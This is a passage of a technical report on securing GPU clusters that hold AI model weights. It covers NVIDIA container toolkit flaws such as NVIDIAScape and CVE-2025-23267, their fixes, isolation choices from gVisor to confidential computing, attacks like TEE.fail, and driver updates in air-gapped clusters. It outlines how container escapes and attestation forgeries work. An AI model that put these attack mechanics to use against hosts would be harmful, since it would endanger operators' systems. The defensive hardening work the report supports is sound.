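Wiz's Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari demonstrated the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers exploit unpublished flaws in current products and the organizers pass the details to the vendors. Wiz says it reported the flaw to NVIDIA on May 17, 2025. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) gives June 5 as the date NVIDIA received the report. NVIDIA published its bulletin on July 15, 59 days after the first date and 40 days after the second.

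Wiz, which sells cloud security, estimated that the flaw could affect thousands of organizations. Google owns Wiz, according to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services*. The figure depends on what counts as affected. A machine with an old toolkit that runs only its owner's images has the flaw, but it's in much less danger than a service where customers upload their own.

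No attack using the flaw is publicly known. CISA, the United States cybersecurity agency, recorded "Exploitation: none" (GCVE, 2025), but it made that assessment less than a day after the flaw's CVE record appeared, so the assessment provides almost no evidence about whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

### The fix in 1.17.8 and the setting that disables the hook

Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw by giving each hook its own environment. kidbomb compared the container descriptions before and after the fix and found a single new variable, which turns debugging off. A hook with any variable of its own no longer inherits the image's variables.

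NVIDIA's release notes for 1.17.8 list the fix only as "Added NVIDIA_CTK_DEBUG environment variable to hooks". An administrator checking the notes to see whether the release was urgent would have taken it for a debugging aid. In the 1.17.7 notes, NVIDIA had also advised people with a particular configuration problem to stay on 1.17.6 until the next release. The advice was reasonable, but 1.17.6 had the flaw too, so anyone who pinned that version and forgot about it stayed exposed, which is why a version pin needs an end date and someone responsible for removing it.

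Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn the hook off with a setting NVIDIA offered, `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook`. The bulletin, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), instructs them to set it to true in `/etc/nvidia-container-toolkit/config.toml`. However, kidbomb configured the toolkit through a file in a different directory, `/etc/nvidia-container-runtime/config.toml`, which NVIDIA's older release notes also mention. Anyone who followed the bulletin exactly may have created a file that the toolkit never reads. Administrators who use the GPU Operator avoid this problem because they pass the setting as an option during installation.

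The setting also covers fewer cases than NVIDIA suggests in its bulletin. NVIDIA lists CDI mode as affected only in versions before 1.17.5, which didn't yet include the `enable-cuda-compat` hook. Some other hook must have caused the exposure in those versions, so a switch for `enable-cuda-compat` can't have helped. Updating was the only dependable fix for machines running them in CDI mode.

The two accounts also differ on the GPU Operator. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as affected, while NVIDIA's bulletin lists 25.3.1 as the fixed version. The bulletin is probably right, because it also explains how to install toolkit 1.17.8 on Operator versions older than 25.3.1.

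### Why the flaw is hard to confirm by testing

kidbomb reproduced the attack independently on toolkit 1.17.7, but only after changing a setting. In that version, the `enable-cuda-compat` hook runs only when `cuda-compat-mode` is set to "hook", and the default is "ldconfig". A standard 1.17.7 installation in legacy mode may therefore have escaped this route, even though NVIDIA lists the version as vulnerable. In 1.17.5 and 1.17.6 the hook ran unless an administrator disabled it.

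It is also unclear why the hook received the image's variables. In *CVE 2025-23266*, kidbomb traced the inheritance to a passage in runc's source code. According to a comment there, the behavior isn't part of the container standard, and runc's developers are afraid to change it. But the passage covers only "startContainer" hooks, which run just before the job starts. NVIDIA's were "createContainer" hooks, which run earlier, so the passage doesn't explain the attack that Wiz demonstrated. runc may also treat the two types differently from one version to the next.

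A security team learns little about the rest of its cluster when the published attack fails on a test machine, because other machines may have a different toolkit setting or a different version of runc. The installed toolkit version is better evidence of whether a machine is vulnerable than a failed test.

### CVE-2025-23267: ldconfig again

The July 2025 bulletin included a second flaw, CVE-2025-23267, which two researchers at Huawei Cloud's Nebula Security Lab found. *CVE-2025-23267* (Li, 2025) explains that the `update-ldcache` hook ran the host's ldconfig on the container's files with too little isolation. When ldconfig wrote its index, it followed links in the container, so an image could make it overwrite files on the host.

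NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.5 and listed its consequences as data tampering and denial of service, with no loss of confidentiality. Li considers it a possible container escape. Linux programs check the host's library index whenever they start, and an attacker who controlled the index could point them to a malicious library. If Li is right, the confidentiality rating is too low, and a lab that ranked flaws by the risk to its model weights would have ranked this one too low.

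### The 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-24260

NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check to time-of-use error on July 1, 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists all toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and all GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected, and scores the flaw 8.5. NVIDIA's description mentions code execution, higher privileges and data tampering, but not the faulty function. It also lacks the sentence that exempted CDI users from CVE-2024-0132. The CDI-based mode had been the default for two feature releases by version 1.19.0, so CDI may not protect against this flaw.

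The fix is in version 1.19.1, which was out by May 22, at least 40 days before the disclosure. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1* reproduces that version's list of seven changes, which includes a correction for Windows users and a new default path but no mention of security. Labs that installed every release were safe before the disclosure, but those that waited for a security notice gave skilled attackers more than a month to compare the old and new source code.

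Linux distributions took longer still. Amazon shipped its corrected package on July 20, 19 days after the disclosure, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says that RHEL 9 and 10 include the fixed version and that no workaround meets the company's standards, so the update is the only real remedy.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* listed no reports of exploitation as of November 13. It also listed no fixed version and suggested, in advice labeled as AI-generated, waiting for an official fix, although one had been available for almost six months by then. ThreatRoundup reported that NHN Cloud blamed its breach on GPU driver flaws, so that breach isn't evidence that the toolkit was exploited.

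### What the flaws have in common

In each of the flaws that NVIDIA or the researchers who found them have explained, a privileged program on the host trusted something chosen by the container image's author. The program trusted a path in CVE-2024-0132, an environment variable in CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) and the destination of a link in CVE-2025-23267. Wiz says NVIDIAScape involved no memory corruption. Rewriting the toolkit in a safer programming language, as Nova's developers are doing for the kernel driver, would not have prevented it.

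Most of the problems come from two small features. Forward compatibility led to CVE-2024-0132, the bypass of its fix, and CVE-2025-23266. Running ldconfig on the container led to the changes in version 1.17.3 and then to CVE-2025-23267. A lab that builds its own images needs neither feature, because it can match the CUDA version in each image to the driver on its hosts and make sure that programs can find the GPU libraries.

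NVIDIA's fixes have held up better when they removed work from the privileged code than when they added a check to it. Skipping links and directories in 1.16.2 failed, while turning off the mounting in 1.17.4 worked until the feature came back in another form. NVIDIA also gave the ldconfig hook a safer copy of the program in 1.17.5 and isolated namespaces in 1.17.7, but still listed 1.17.7 as vulnerable to CVE-2025-23267. Another race condition was found in 2026, so operators should expect more flaws of this kind and set up their hosts to limit the damage from the next one.

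### Five checks for a GPU host

The table shows what each check would have done against the flaws NVIDIA has published.

| Check | What it would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit 1.19.1 or later | Every flaw described here | Attacks made before each fix existed, including 138 days of the bypass CVE-2025-23359 |
| CDI in place of legacy mode | CVE-2024-0132 and probably its bypass; CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2025-23267 from version 1.17.5 on | Both 2025 flaws in older versions; NVIDIA gives no exemption for CVE-2026-24260 |
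| Optional hooks off | CVE-2025-23266 in legacy mode | CVE-2025-23267, unless `update-ldcache` is off too |
| Host sockets out of reach | The step from reading files to root in CVE-2024-0132 and its bypass | The reading itself; all of CVE-2025-23266 |
| Only signed images | Crafted images from outsiders, for every flaw that needs one | Images from an insider or a compromised build system |

The command `nvidia-ctk --version` shows the toolkit's version on a host. The CVE-2024-0132 flaw was in a separate library package. Before 1.18.0, that package's version could differ from the toolkit's, so on hosts with older releases the auditor should also run `nvidia-container-cli --version`. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit from a container image, so the host's package list may not include it. In that case the auditor can read the version from the image's tag. The newest version in NVIDIA's release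 notes is 1.20.1.

The toolkit runs while a container starts, so administrators can usually update it without stopping running jobs. Some installation methods restart the container manager, so it's worth testing on one machine how that affects a long job. A lab still has far less reason to delay a toolkit update than a driver update, and a seven-day deadline is lenient for a flaw that can be exploited with a three-line file.

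The toolkit has used the Container Device Interface (CDI) by default since version 1.18.0, but a cluster can still run the old mounting code. An old configuration file may still set legacy mode. Docker's `--gpus` option can call NVIDIA's old hook without going through the newer runtime. Enroot, a container tool that many training clusters use with the job scheduler Slurm, calls `nvidia-container-cli` directly, so a CDI setting in the runtime's configuration doesn't affect its jobs.

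The surest way to tell whether a container uses legacy mode is to start a GPU job as usual and read `config.json`, the file on the host that describes the container to runc. If the file lists `nvidia-container-runtime-hook` among the "prestart" hooks, the container used legacy mode. It also shows every other hook that ran and which variables each received. Enroot doesn't use runc, so the auditor has to look at Enroot's own hook scripts instead.

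Since version 1.20.0, administrators can disable individual hooks in the default mode with the `nvcdi-disable-hooks` setting. A lab that matches its images to its drivers can turn off the `enable-cuda-compat` hook permanently. Disabling `update-ldcache` is riskier, because many programs use the index it builds to find the CUDA driver library. The lab would have to give those programs the library's location another way and test the result with its real jobs.

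Ordinary jobs should not have the socket of Docker or of containerd, the manager that Kubernetes usually uses, mounted inside them. Kubernetes can block deliberate mounts by rejecting any job that requests a host directory, but an escape like CVE-2024-0132 could still expose the sockets. SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts programs according to labels, can stop a container from connecting to an exposed host socket if the administrator has enabled SELinux for containers.

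The toolkit also automatically adds the sockets of some of NVIDIA's own services to containers. Version 1.19.1 added the `disable-ipc-discoverer` option, which stops the toolkit from looking for these sockets. Using it would keep the persistence daemon's socket out of containers, which would resolve the Red Hat customer's complaint, but jobs that rely on one of the other services could fail.

Hiding the sockets doesn't stop an attacker from reading files, so weights and long-lived keys shouldn't be stored unencrypted on the disk of a machine that runs other people's containers.

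### Deciding which images may run

Image signing can help even against undiscovered flaws, because it keeps out the crafted images that most of these attacks need, but it's easy to misconfigure.

The lab's build system signs each image with a private key. When someone asks Kubernetes to start a job, a program called an admission controller checks the image for a valid signature and rejects the request if there isn't one. A researcher who finds a useful image on a public site therefore has to bring it in through the build system, where staff can scan it and rebuild it from parts they trust. Even a lab that runs only its own code needs this step, because its images are usually built on top of images made by others.

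The lab can repeat the error in CVE-2024-0132 when it checks image signatures. An image's tag, such as "latest", is a label that its owner can move to a different image. If the admission controller checks the signature under a tag and the server downloads the image under the same tag a minute later, the server may get a different image from the one checked. The controller should replace the tag with the image's digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, and the server should use that digest to download the image.

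A signature only shows who approved an image, so a build system that signs everything it produces will also sign an image containing a malicious package. The scan before signing should therefore look for features used in known exploits of the toolkit, such as links that point outside the image's own directories or `LD_PRELOAD` among its environment variables. Some harmless images set `LD_PRELOAD` to load a faster memory allocator, so the rule needs a short, reviewed list of exceptions.

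The admission controller's rules for GPU hosts should cover environment variables and storage volumes as well as images. Users can set variables in a job description, and the container receives them along with the image's own. Trend Micro's version of the 2024 attack used a volume that two containers shared, and an image scan would not show what is on a volume. The rules should also reject any request for privileged mode outside the few namespaces that need it, such as the GPU Operator's.

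All of this works only if every job goes through Kubernetes. A user who can log in to a GPU host and run Docker commands bypasses the admission controller and, as Docker's team says, effectively has root on the host. Clusters that run both Kubernetes and Slurm need the signature check in both. An auditor can test this by trying to start a harmless unsigned image through each route a researcher could use, including undocumented ones.

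## Choosing a stronger boundary between a GPU job and its host

Even if a lab installs every patch on time, an attacker can still compromise a server through a flaw that nobody has reported. How much the attacker gains depends largely on whose kernel runs NVIDIA's driver. With ordinary containers, it's the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits the driver from inside one job gains control of the host and every other job on it. Operators accept that risk partly because containers barely slow down GPU work.

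A lab that wants more protection can filter what a job sends to the host's driver, or give the job a virtual machine with its own copy of the driver. It can also partition one GPU among several jobs, but people do that mainly to save money, and it protects the host less than the name suggests.

### gVisor: a filter in front of the host's driver

gVisor puts a program called the Sentry between a job and the Linux kernel. The Sentry receives the job's system calls (its requests to the kernel) and carries out most of the work itself. A seccomp filter limits the calls that the Sentry can make to the host, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still has few ways to attack Linux. gVisor's developers give the example of CVE-2022-0185, a flaw in the Linux kernel that neither the job nor a hijacked Sentry could reach.

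The protection is much weaker for requests to the GPU. The Sentry copies the data of each permitted ioctl into its own memory, adjusts any pointers and passes the request to NVIDIA's driver on the host. It doesn't check the buffers that the GPU will use for direct memory access. The developers chose the permitted ioctls by running many GPU programs and noting what they needed. gVisor therefore blocks attacks on rarely used parts of the driver, but an attacker can still exploit a flaw in an ioctl that CUDA needs and take control of the host.

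Quarkslab's attack on the kernel modules began with a flaw in unified memory. gVisor supports unified memory, so its Sentry might have passed the harmful request along. But gVisor would have kept the job from reaching the webcam that the attack used in a later step.

gVisor didn't stop CVE-2024-0132, the path-checking flaw in the container toolkit, because the toolkit mounts files from the host's side while the container is starting. Wiz confirmed that the host's files could appear inside the sandbox. The last step, taking control through Docker's socket, needed changes on some Linux distributions.

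Some of gVisor's limits conflict with other security advice. Its guide lists legacy mode as the only supported mode of NVIDIA's container runtime, but CDI avoided several of the toolkit's flaws. gVisor also accepts only the exact driver versions on its list, which follows the versions in Google's Kubernetes service. If NVIDIA releases an urgent fix before gVisor supports it, the operator has to delay the fix or run the jobs without gVisor. gVisor has an option to force an older request format, but its developers don't support using it. They also warn that Kubernetes setups outside Google's cloud might not work, which matters to a lab with its own data center.

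gVisor's developers describe the slowdown for GPU jobs as negligible but give no figures. That is plausible for long calculations, because CUDA places most work in the GPU's queue without an ioctl. A job that constantly reads small files or starts new programs makes many more system calls and could slow down noticeably, so an operator should time its own jobs before adopting gVisor.

Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* advises customers not to let sandboxed pods take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them. gVisor is a sensible extra layer for code that a lab doesn't trust, since most such code can attack Linux as well as the GPU driver, but it's a poor choice as the only barrier between that code and a valuable model.

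### A virtual machine with a whole GPU

With GPU passthrough, the hypervisor gives a virtual machine (the "guest") direct control of a physical GPU. On a Linux host, a small standard driver called VFIO reserves the GPU and sets up the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only the guest's memory. NVIDIA's kernel driver runs inside the guest, so the host doesn't need to load it for that GPU.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver controls the guest's kernel and everything else in that virtual machine, including any model weights there. But the other seven GPUs may belong to other virtual machines, and reaching those normally takes a flaw in the hypervisor or a stolen administrator account. A container escape through NVIDIA's toolkit also gives the attacker control of only the guest, because the toolkit's host is the guest virtual machine rather than the physical server.

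Passthrough therefore protects a model only if hostile code runs in a different virtual machine. If a lab runs a student's experiment and a production model in two containers in the same virtual machine, the hypervisor does not isolate them from each other. Kata Containers, which NVIDIA's GPU Operator supports, avoids this by starting each Kubernetes pod in its own small virtual machine.

Some risks remain on the host's side. The guest's root account controls a real GPU, so the operator should reset the GPU and check its firmware before giving it to someone else. The operator should also keep Access Control Services on and, on an HGX server, use Fabric Manager to isolate the guests' GPUs from each other. Attackers can sometimes reach the hypervisor too. According to ThreatRoundup, NHN Cloud says attackers used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to breach containers and one of its hypervisors,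 but it hasn't disclosed which flaws.

Few reliable figures show how much passthrough alone slows a job. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested only virtual machines, so its results don't show how much slower they are than a bare server. The GPU calculates at the same speed in both. Any slowdown comes from the CPU, host memory and network, and depends on settings such as whether the guest's processor cores and memory are close to its GPU. A lab can measure the slowdown on one server in a day by running the same job with and without the virtual machine.

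### vGPU puts NVIDIA's code back on the host

Many small jobs don't need a whole data-center GPU. NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one. Each virtual machine has its own driver and what appears to be its own GPU. A program on the host, the Virtual GPU Manager, assigns memory to the virtual machines and schedules their work.

The manager has to accept requests from every guest. A customer who rents a virtual machine usually has root inside it, so a hostile customer can send the manager malformed requests without first compromising the guest's driver. If one of those requests triggers a flaw in the manager, the attacker may gain control of the host and all the virtual machines on it.

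NVIDIA has disclosed flaws of this kind repeatedly. CVE-2025-23284, disclosed in August 2025, could let a malicious guest overflow a buffer in the manager and possibly run code, according to GCVE (2025). *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* (Underhill, 2026) describes CVE-2025-33220, disclosed in January 2026, as a use-after-free that could let a guest compromise the hypervisor. It affected VMware vSphere, XenServer, and Red Hat and Ubuntu virtualization software, so changing hypervisors wouldn't have helped. NVIDIA knew of no attacks at the time. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* records another use-after-free in the manager, from May 2026.

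According to HardverFokusz.hu, the critical flaw in the September 2026 bulletin, CVE-2026-47574, was in the manager for Linux. NVIDIA must have rated it as exploitable over a network, because its score is 9.9 and CVSS 3.1 allows at most 9.3 for a flaw exploitable only from the local machine. An operator who assumes that only someone logged in to a guest could exploit it may be underestimating it.

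None of these flaws would let a guest escape from a server that uses passthrough, because the host has no vGPU manager. A lab that shares GPUs through vGPU loses that advantage and saves little on frontier models, which usually fill whole GPUs. vGPU is more suitable for office desktops and small internal tools, on hosts that never hold valuable weights.

How much a job slows down depends mostly on the other guests sharing its GPU. When guests take turns on the GPU, each gets less time whenever the others are busy, so a single percentage would be meaningless.

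### MIG divides the hardware but not the driver

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) can split an A100 or H100 into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own arithmetic units and its own share of the GPU's memory, cache and memory connections. A busy job in one instance can't take memory bandwidth from another, and in normal operation, programs in different instances can't read each other's data.

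One kernel driver and one copy of the GSP firmware manage all seven MIG instances on a GPU. If the jobs run in containers, that driver is in the host's kernel, so an attacker who breaks it controls the host, just as they would without MIG. An operator can also assign MIG instances to separate virtual machines, but this uses vGPU, which again requires the vGPU manager on the host. MIG makes sharing more predictable and blocks some ways for one job to spy on another, but it doesn't replace a virtual machine.

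The partitioning code can be faulty too. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197* describes an error in how the Linux driver prepared the GPU's memory routing, which could corrupt data or hang the GPU while someone changed the partitions. The error scored 6.5 for severity and was rated as posing no risk to confidentiality. Versions 535.309.01 and 580.159.03 fixed it. Even with the fix, administrators should change partitions only when no job is using the GPU.

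Seven equal MIG instances on an A100 use 98 of its 108 blocks of arithmetic units, leaving about 9% idle. Instances on an A100 or H100 also can't exchange data directly over NVLink, so nobody can train a large model across them. MIG can't be combined with gVisor, because gVisor doesn't expose the device files that MIG needs.

### Confidential computing: protecting the job from its host

Passthrough protects the host and its other guests from a hostile job, but the hypervisor and anyone who controls it can still read the guest's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, which is valuable to a lab that runs its model on another company's machines.

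According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), confidential computing on an H100 server requires a CPU with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, and a hypervisor that supports that feature. Both features encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. The hypervisor can still stop the machine or deny it processor time, but any memory it copies is encrypted.

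The GPU then starts in its confidential mode, in which it runs only firmware it has verified and blocks the host's access to its memory. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the driver encrypts data for the session and places it in a bounce buffer, an area that both can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it. Commands are also encrypted.

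A dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was protected, so the lab asks for attestation before sending anything secret. In attestation, the CPU signs a report on the software that the virtual machine started with, and the GPU signs one on its own firmware and settings. The lab's key server, which runs on a machine the lab trusts, checks the signatures and compares the contents with a list of approved versions. It sends the key that decrypts the weights only if both reports pass. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU also withholds its session keys until then.

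The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, and the driver sends them to the GPU through the bounce buffers. If the lab skips the check, or stores the key in the virtual machine's disk image to make restarts easier, the host can take the key and decrypt the weights.

The GPU's generation determines how far the protection extends. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its NVLink traffic, so H100s have to go through the host to communicate securely with each other. Blackwell adds both kinds of encryption, so a lab whose model needs eight GPUs has a much stronger reason to use confidential mode on B200s than on H100s.

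### The driver is still inside the trusted part

Confidential computing doesn't reduce the lab's dependence on NVIDIA's code. The kernel driver, the CUDA libraries and the closed GSP firmware handle the weights or the keys that protect them. A malicious job that compromises the driver inside the protected virtual machine can still read the unencrypted weights, and so can an employee who is allowed to log in to that machine.

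Attestation doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws. Asad and Grunseid used driver 595.71.05 in their tests, and NVIDIA has since fixed CVE-2026-65152 in version 595.112.13. A virtual machine with the older driver could still produce genuine reports, so the key server would have to check the driver version and reject it. The lab therefore has to raise its minimum approved version after each security release. It also has to make sure that the reports cover the disk holding the driver, because a report on the start-up software alone may not cover it.

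Confidential mode also makes some troubleshooting harder. It turns off the tools that record what the GPU is calculating, since their output could leak protected data. Staff can still measure a job's overall speed and trace its requests from inside the virtual machine.

### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the performance overhead on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX. They ran each job with protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. They assumed the protection was secure. Both work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the overhead being low.

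| Job | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Serving on one GPU, corrected software | Usually under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |

The big difference between the first two rows comes from how the software submits work to the GPU. Submitting one piece of work took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A language model can require about 180 submissions for each token it produces. In a simplified test, sending them one at a time made confidential mode 2.4 times slower than normal mode, while recording them once and replaying them as a single "CUDA graph" cut the slowdown to 4%.

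Confidential mode also made the GPU wait while the unmodified software copied each finished token back to the CPU. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token during that copy. The corrected version gives the copying to a separate worker, but most serving software didn't yet include this change. A lab that turns on confidential mode without it could see the 34–39% loss and wrongly blame the hardware.

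With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic becomes the main source of overhead. It reduced bandwidth by 10–18%, which slowed training more than serving because GPUs exchange results constantly during training. Training with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer than without encryption, because the calculations were faster and the exchanges took up a larger share of the time. With eight GPUs, serving lost about 14% of its performance for 256-token replies and about 1% for 2,048-token replies.

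Loading a model takes longer too. The encrypted path to the GPU carried between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with about 52 without encryption. At those speeds, loading the roughly 60 gigabytes of gpt-oss-120b takes 6 to 17 seconds instead of one or two. The delay hardly matters for a model that then runs for weeks.

The training figure covers only one server, but a frontier model trains on thousands. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets network cards exchange data directly with GPU memory, so everything sent between servers must pass through the CPU and be encrypted there. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that overhead. It could easily be larger than the single-server 10–13%, which is therefore a poor basis for planning a large training run. A standard called TDISP is supposed to let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly,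 but their test system didn't support it yet.

### Attacks on confidential computing

The best-known attack on this arrangement, TEE.fail, targets the CPU. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published it in October 2025. They placed a probe, built for under $1,000, between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Intel's and AMD's encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used those repetitions to recover secret keys used for attestation.

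They could use such a key to sign a false report for an Intel virtual machine that had no protection. Combined with a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU, the false report made an AI job look protected when the host could read everything. The lab's key server would have approved the machine and sent it the key for decrypting the weights.

The attacker needs physical access to a server and root on its host. NVIDIA responded publicly that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk to its GPUs. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope for their products. That is a reasonable answer for a lab with its own guarded data center, but it's much less reassuring for a lab that rents, because the people with physical access and root work for the company that confidential computing was supposed to keep out. Anthropic's capacity at Colossus 1, for example, is in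 a building owned by a competitor, whose technicians can open the servers.

In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, an attack that needs no probe. It lets someone who controls the host interfere with a program inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, but it needs the processor's feature for running two threads on one core. The flaw was in AMD's processors, so AMD had to fix it by updating their built-in code. A lab that relies on confidential GPUs therefore has to follow the CPU maker's security bulletins as closely as NVIDIA's.

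The feature is still useful despite these attacks. Without it, an administrator at the hosting company can copy a guest's memory with ordinary tools and leave little trace. The feature forces that administrator to tamper with hardware or exploit a processor flaw that the operator hasn't yet patched. A rental contract can partly address the remaining risk, for example by requiring locked cages, cameras and two people present whenever anyone opens a server.

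### Matching the boundary to the cluster

When a training job fills a whole server, a virtual machine around it protects no other jobs, because none share the server. Smaller jobs in the cluster should run on other servers, with a separate virtual machine for each user or AI agent. This protects the weights without slowing the main training run.

Servers that answer users' requests hold finished models for long periods. Users normally send them text, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the serving software before reaching the driver. Many services also let the model run code for the user. That code rarely needs a GPU and should run on machines without one, so that it can't reach the driver.

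A lab that rents capacity may not control the host. It should ask the provider whether other customers share the server, and whether it is renting whole GPUs or vGPU shares, because a vGPU share can look like a whole GPU from inside a virtual machine.

| Case | Boundary to choose | Price | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster of one lab | Containers on servers that run a single trusted job; a virtual machine with whole GPUs for each untrusted job, on other servers | Some spare capacity, and the virtual machines' overhead on small jobs | The weights, if hostile code gets into the training job itself |
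| Serving cluster | A virtual machine with whole GPUs for each model; confidential mode if the lab doesn't fully trust the host's administrators | About 1–3% for confidential mode with well-tuned software, more for short replies | The weights, if an attacker breaks the serving software |
| Rented shared capacity | Whole servers where possible, otherwise whole GPUs; confidential mode, with attestation before the lab releases any key; no vGPU or shared containers for valuable weights | As for serving; 10–13% for training on one server, unknown across many | Physical attacks by the host's staff, and unpatched flaws in the CPU or in NVIDIA's firmware |

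## Getting driver updates into clusters with restricted networks

A virtual machine limits what an attacker gains from a driver flaw, but staff still have to update the driver, whether it runs on the host or inside every guest. A server with an internet connection can download the new version directly. Clusters that hold valuable models often have only a filtered connection or none ("air-gapped"), so staff must bring in each update through an intermediate machine or on a disk.

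### Driver branches and their end dates

NVIDIA maintains several driver branches, and a cluster's branch determines how long it receives fixes. According to NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*, a new feature branch appears about every quarter for people who want to try new functions early. Production branches, which NVIDIA qualifies for data centers, get fixes for up to a year. Long-term support branches last three years.

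NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists support as ending in June 2028 for R580, a long-term branch, and in March 2027 for R595, a production branch. Support for R535, an older long-term branch, ended in June 2026, so the December bulletin has no fix for it. The same information is in `releases.json`, which a script can check to warn administrators before their branch loses support.

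R580 is the safest choice for most restricted clusters because staff can keep installing fixes without changing branches. Newer branches can lose support quickly. HardverFokusz.hu lists 615.71.09 among the corrected Linux drivers from September, but the December fixes cover only R580, R595 and R620. An operator who moved to R615 in September would have had to change branches again within ten weeks.

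NVIDIA offers long-term support fixes only "on a reasonable effort basis", however, and its comparison of the branches mentions quarterly releases for just the first year. R580 was still receiving fixes in December 2026, 14 months after the October 2025 bulletin, so NVIDIA has exceeded that minimum so far.

### Which versions have to match

An update has to replace several pieces of software together, and some of them work only with one exact version of the others.

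| Part | What it must match | Usual result of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | The Linux kernel running on the node | The modules don't load, so the node has no working GPU |
| GSP firmware | The exact release of the kernel driver | The GPU doesn't start |
| User-space driver libraries | The exact release of the kernel driver | New GPU programs fail |
| Fabric Manager on servers older than the B200 | The exact driver release | The service stops, and CUDA jobs on the server fail |
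| Fabric Manager on B200 and later servers | The driver branch before R620; versions are separate from R620 on | The service may not start |
| CUDA version used by a job | A minimum driver version | The job fails or loses some functions |
| Container toolkit | No exact version, though some functions need a recent driver | Those functions are missing |

A mismatch between the kernel driver and its libraries often appears partway through an update, when the libraries are new but the old driver is still running. Programs then report a "Driver/library version mismatch", which Hill's *GPU Troubleshooting Guide* describes as common after driver updates. Restarting the node usually fixes it. Automatic updates should be off on GPU nodes because they can cause this mismatch at any time.

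Fabric Manager, the service that sets up the links between GPUs, checks the loaded driver when it starts and quits if the two are incompatible. Even two releases from the same branch can fail this check. Launchpad's *Nvidia fabric-manager-535 version incompatible with Nvidia Driver* describes an eight-GPU A100 server where the newest available driver and Fabric Manager packages had different version numbers. Another user had the same problem with R550 and solved it by installing Ubuntu's "server" edition of the driver, whose version matched Fabric Manager's. Administrators should take both packages from one source and pin their exact versions.

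According to NVIDIA, Fabric Manager has had its own version numbers, starting at 2.0, since driver release 620. Operators can now install it separately from the driver on the B200 and later, but on an H100 or A100 server it still has to match a library that comes with the driver.

### Changing the driver without rebuilding every job

A large lab may have thousands of container images built with different versions of CUDA. If each driver update required rebuilding them, few labs could install a security fix within a week.

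Labs don't have to rebuild their programs when they install a newer driver, because it runs programs built with older versions of CUDA. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* calls this backward compatibility and describes it as the simplest way to upgrade. It guarantees that a program will run, but not that it will run at the same speed or produce exactly the same numbers, so a lab should still compare a short training run on the old and new drivers.

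The reverse case, a new program on an old driver, has more conditions. Within one major version of CUDA, a program built with a later release can usually run on an earlier driver. NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* gives the minimum as driver 580 for CUDA 13, 525 for CUDA 12 and 450 for CUDA 11. Some programs are exceptions because they contain PTX, an intermediate code that the driver translates for the particular GPU. An older driver may be unable to translate PTX from a newer CUDA release. *CUDA*, a set of technical notes, quotes NVIDIA's instruction to upgrade the driver for such programs.

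A job that needs a newer major version of CUDA than the driver supports, such as CUDA 13 on R535, can use forward compatibility, the feature behind several of the container toolkit's worst flaws. This method needs a `cuda-compat` package and, according to NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility*, works only on data-center GPUs and a few other products. The package doesn't update the kernel driver, so a researcher may get a new program running this way without anyone noticing that the node's driver is years old.

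### Bringing the packages inside

The administrator first chooses where to get the update. NVIDIA publishes installers, packages and driver containers. Linux distributors such as Ubuntu build their own packages, which may arrive later but come with modules already signed for Secure Boot. A cloud provider may supply a whole machine image, and the lab then has to ask which driver and toolkit versions it contains.

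Next, someone downloads the files on a machine outside the cluster, checks the supplier's signatures, and should also record the digest of each container image. The lab then copies everything to an internal repository. IBM's *Installing the NVIDIA GPU Operator* does this with a "jump host", a machine that can reach both the internet and the internal network.

A jump host is convenient, but it leaves the cluster partly connected. An attacker who takes over the host could replace a driver package before it reaches the cluster, and the nodes would install the replacement as root. The jump host needs at least as much protection as the GPU Operator's namespace, and the internal repository should check signatures again. A lab with a true air gap carries the files across on removable media.

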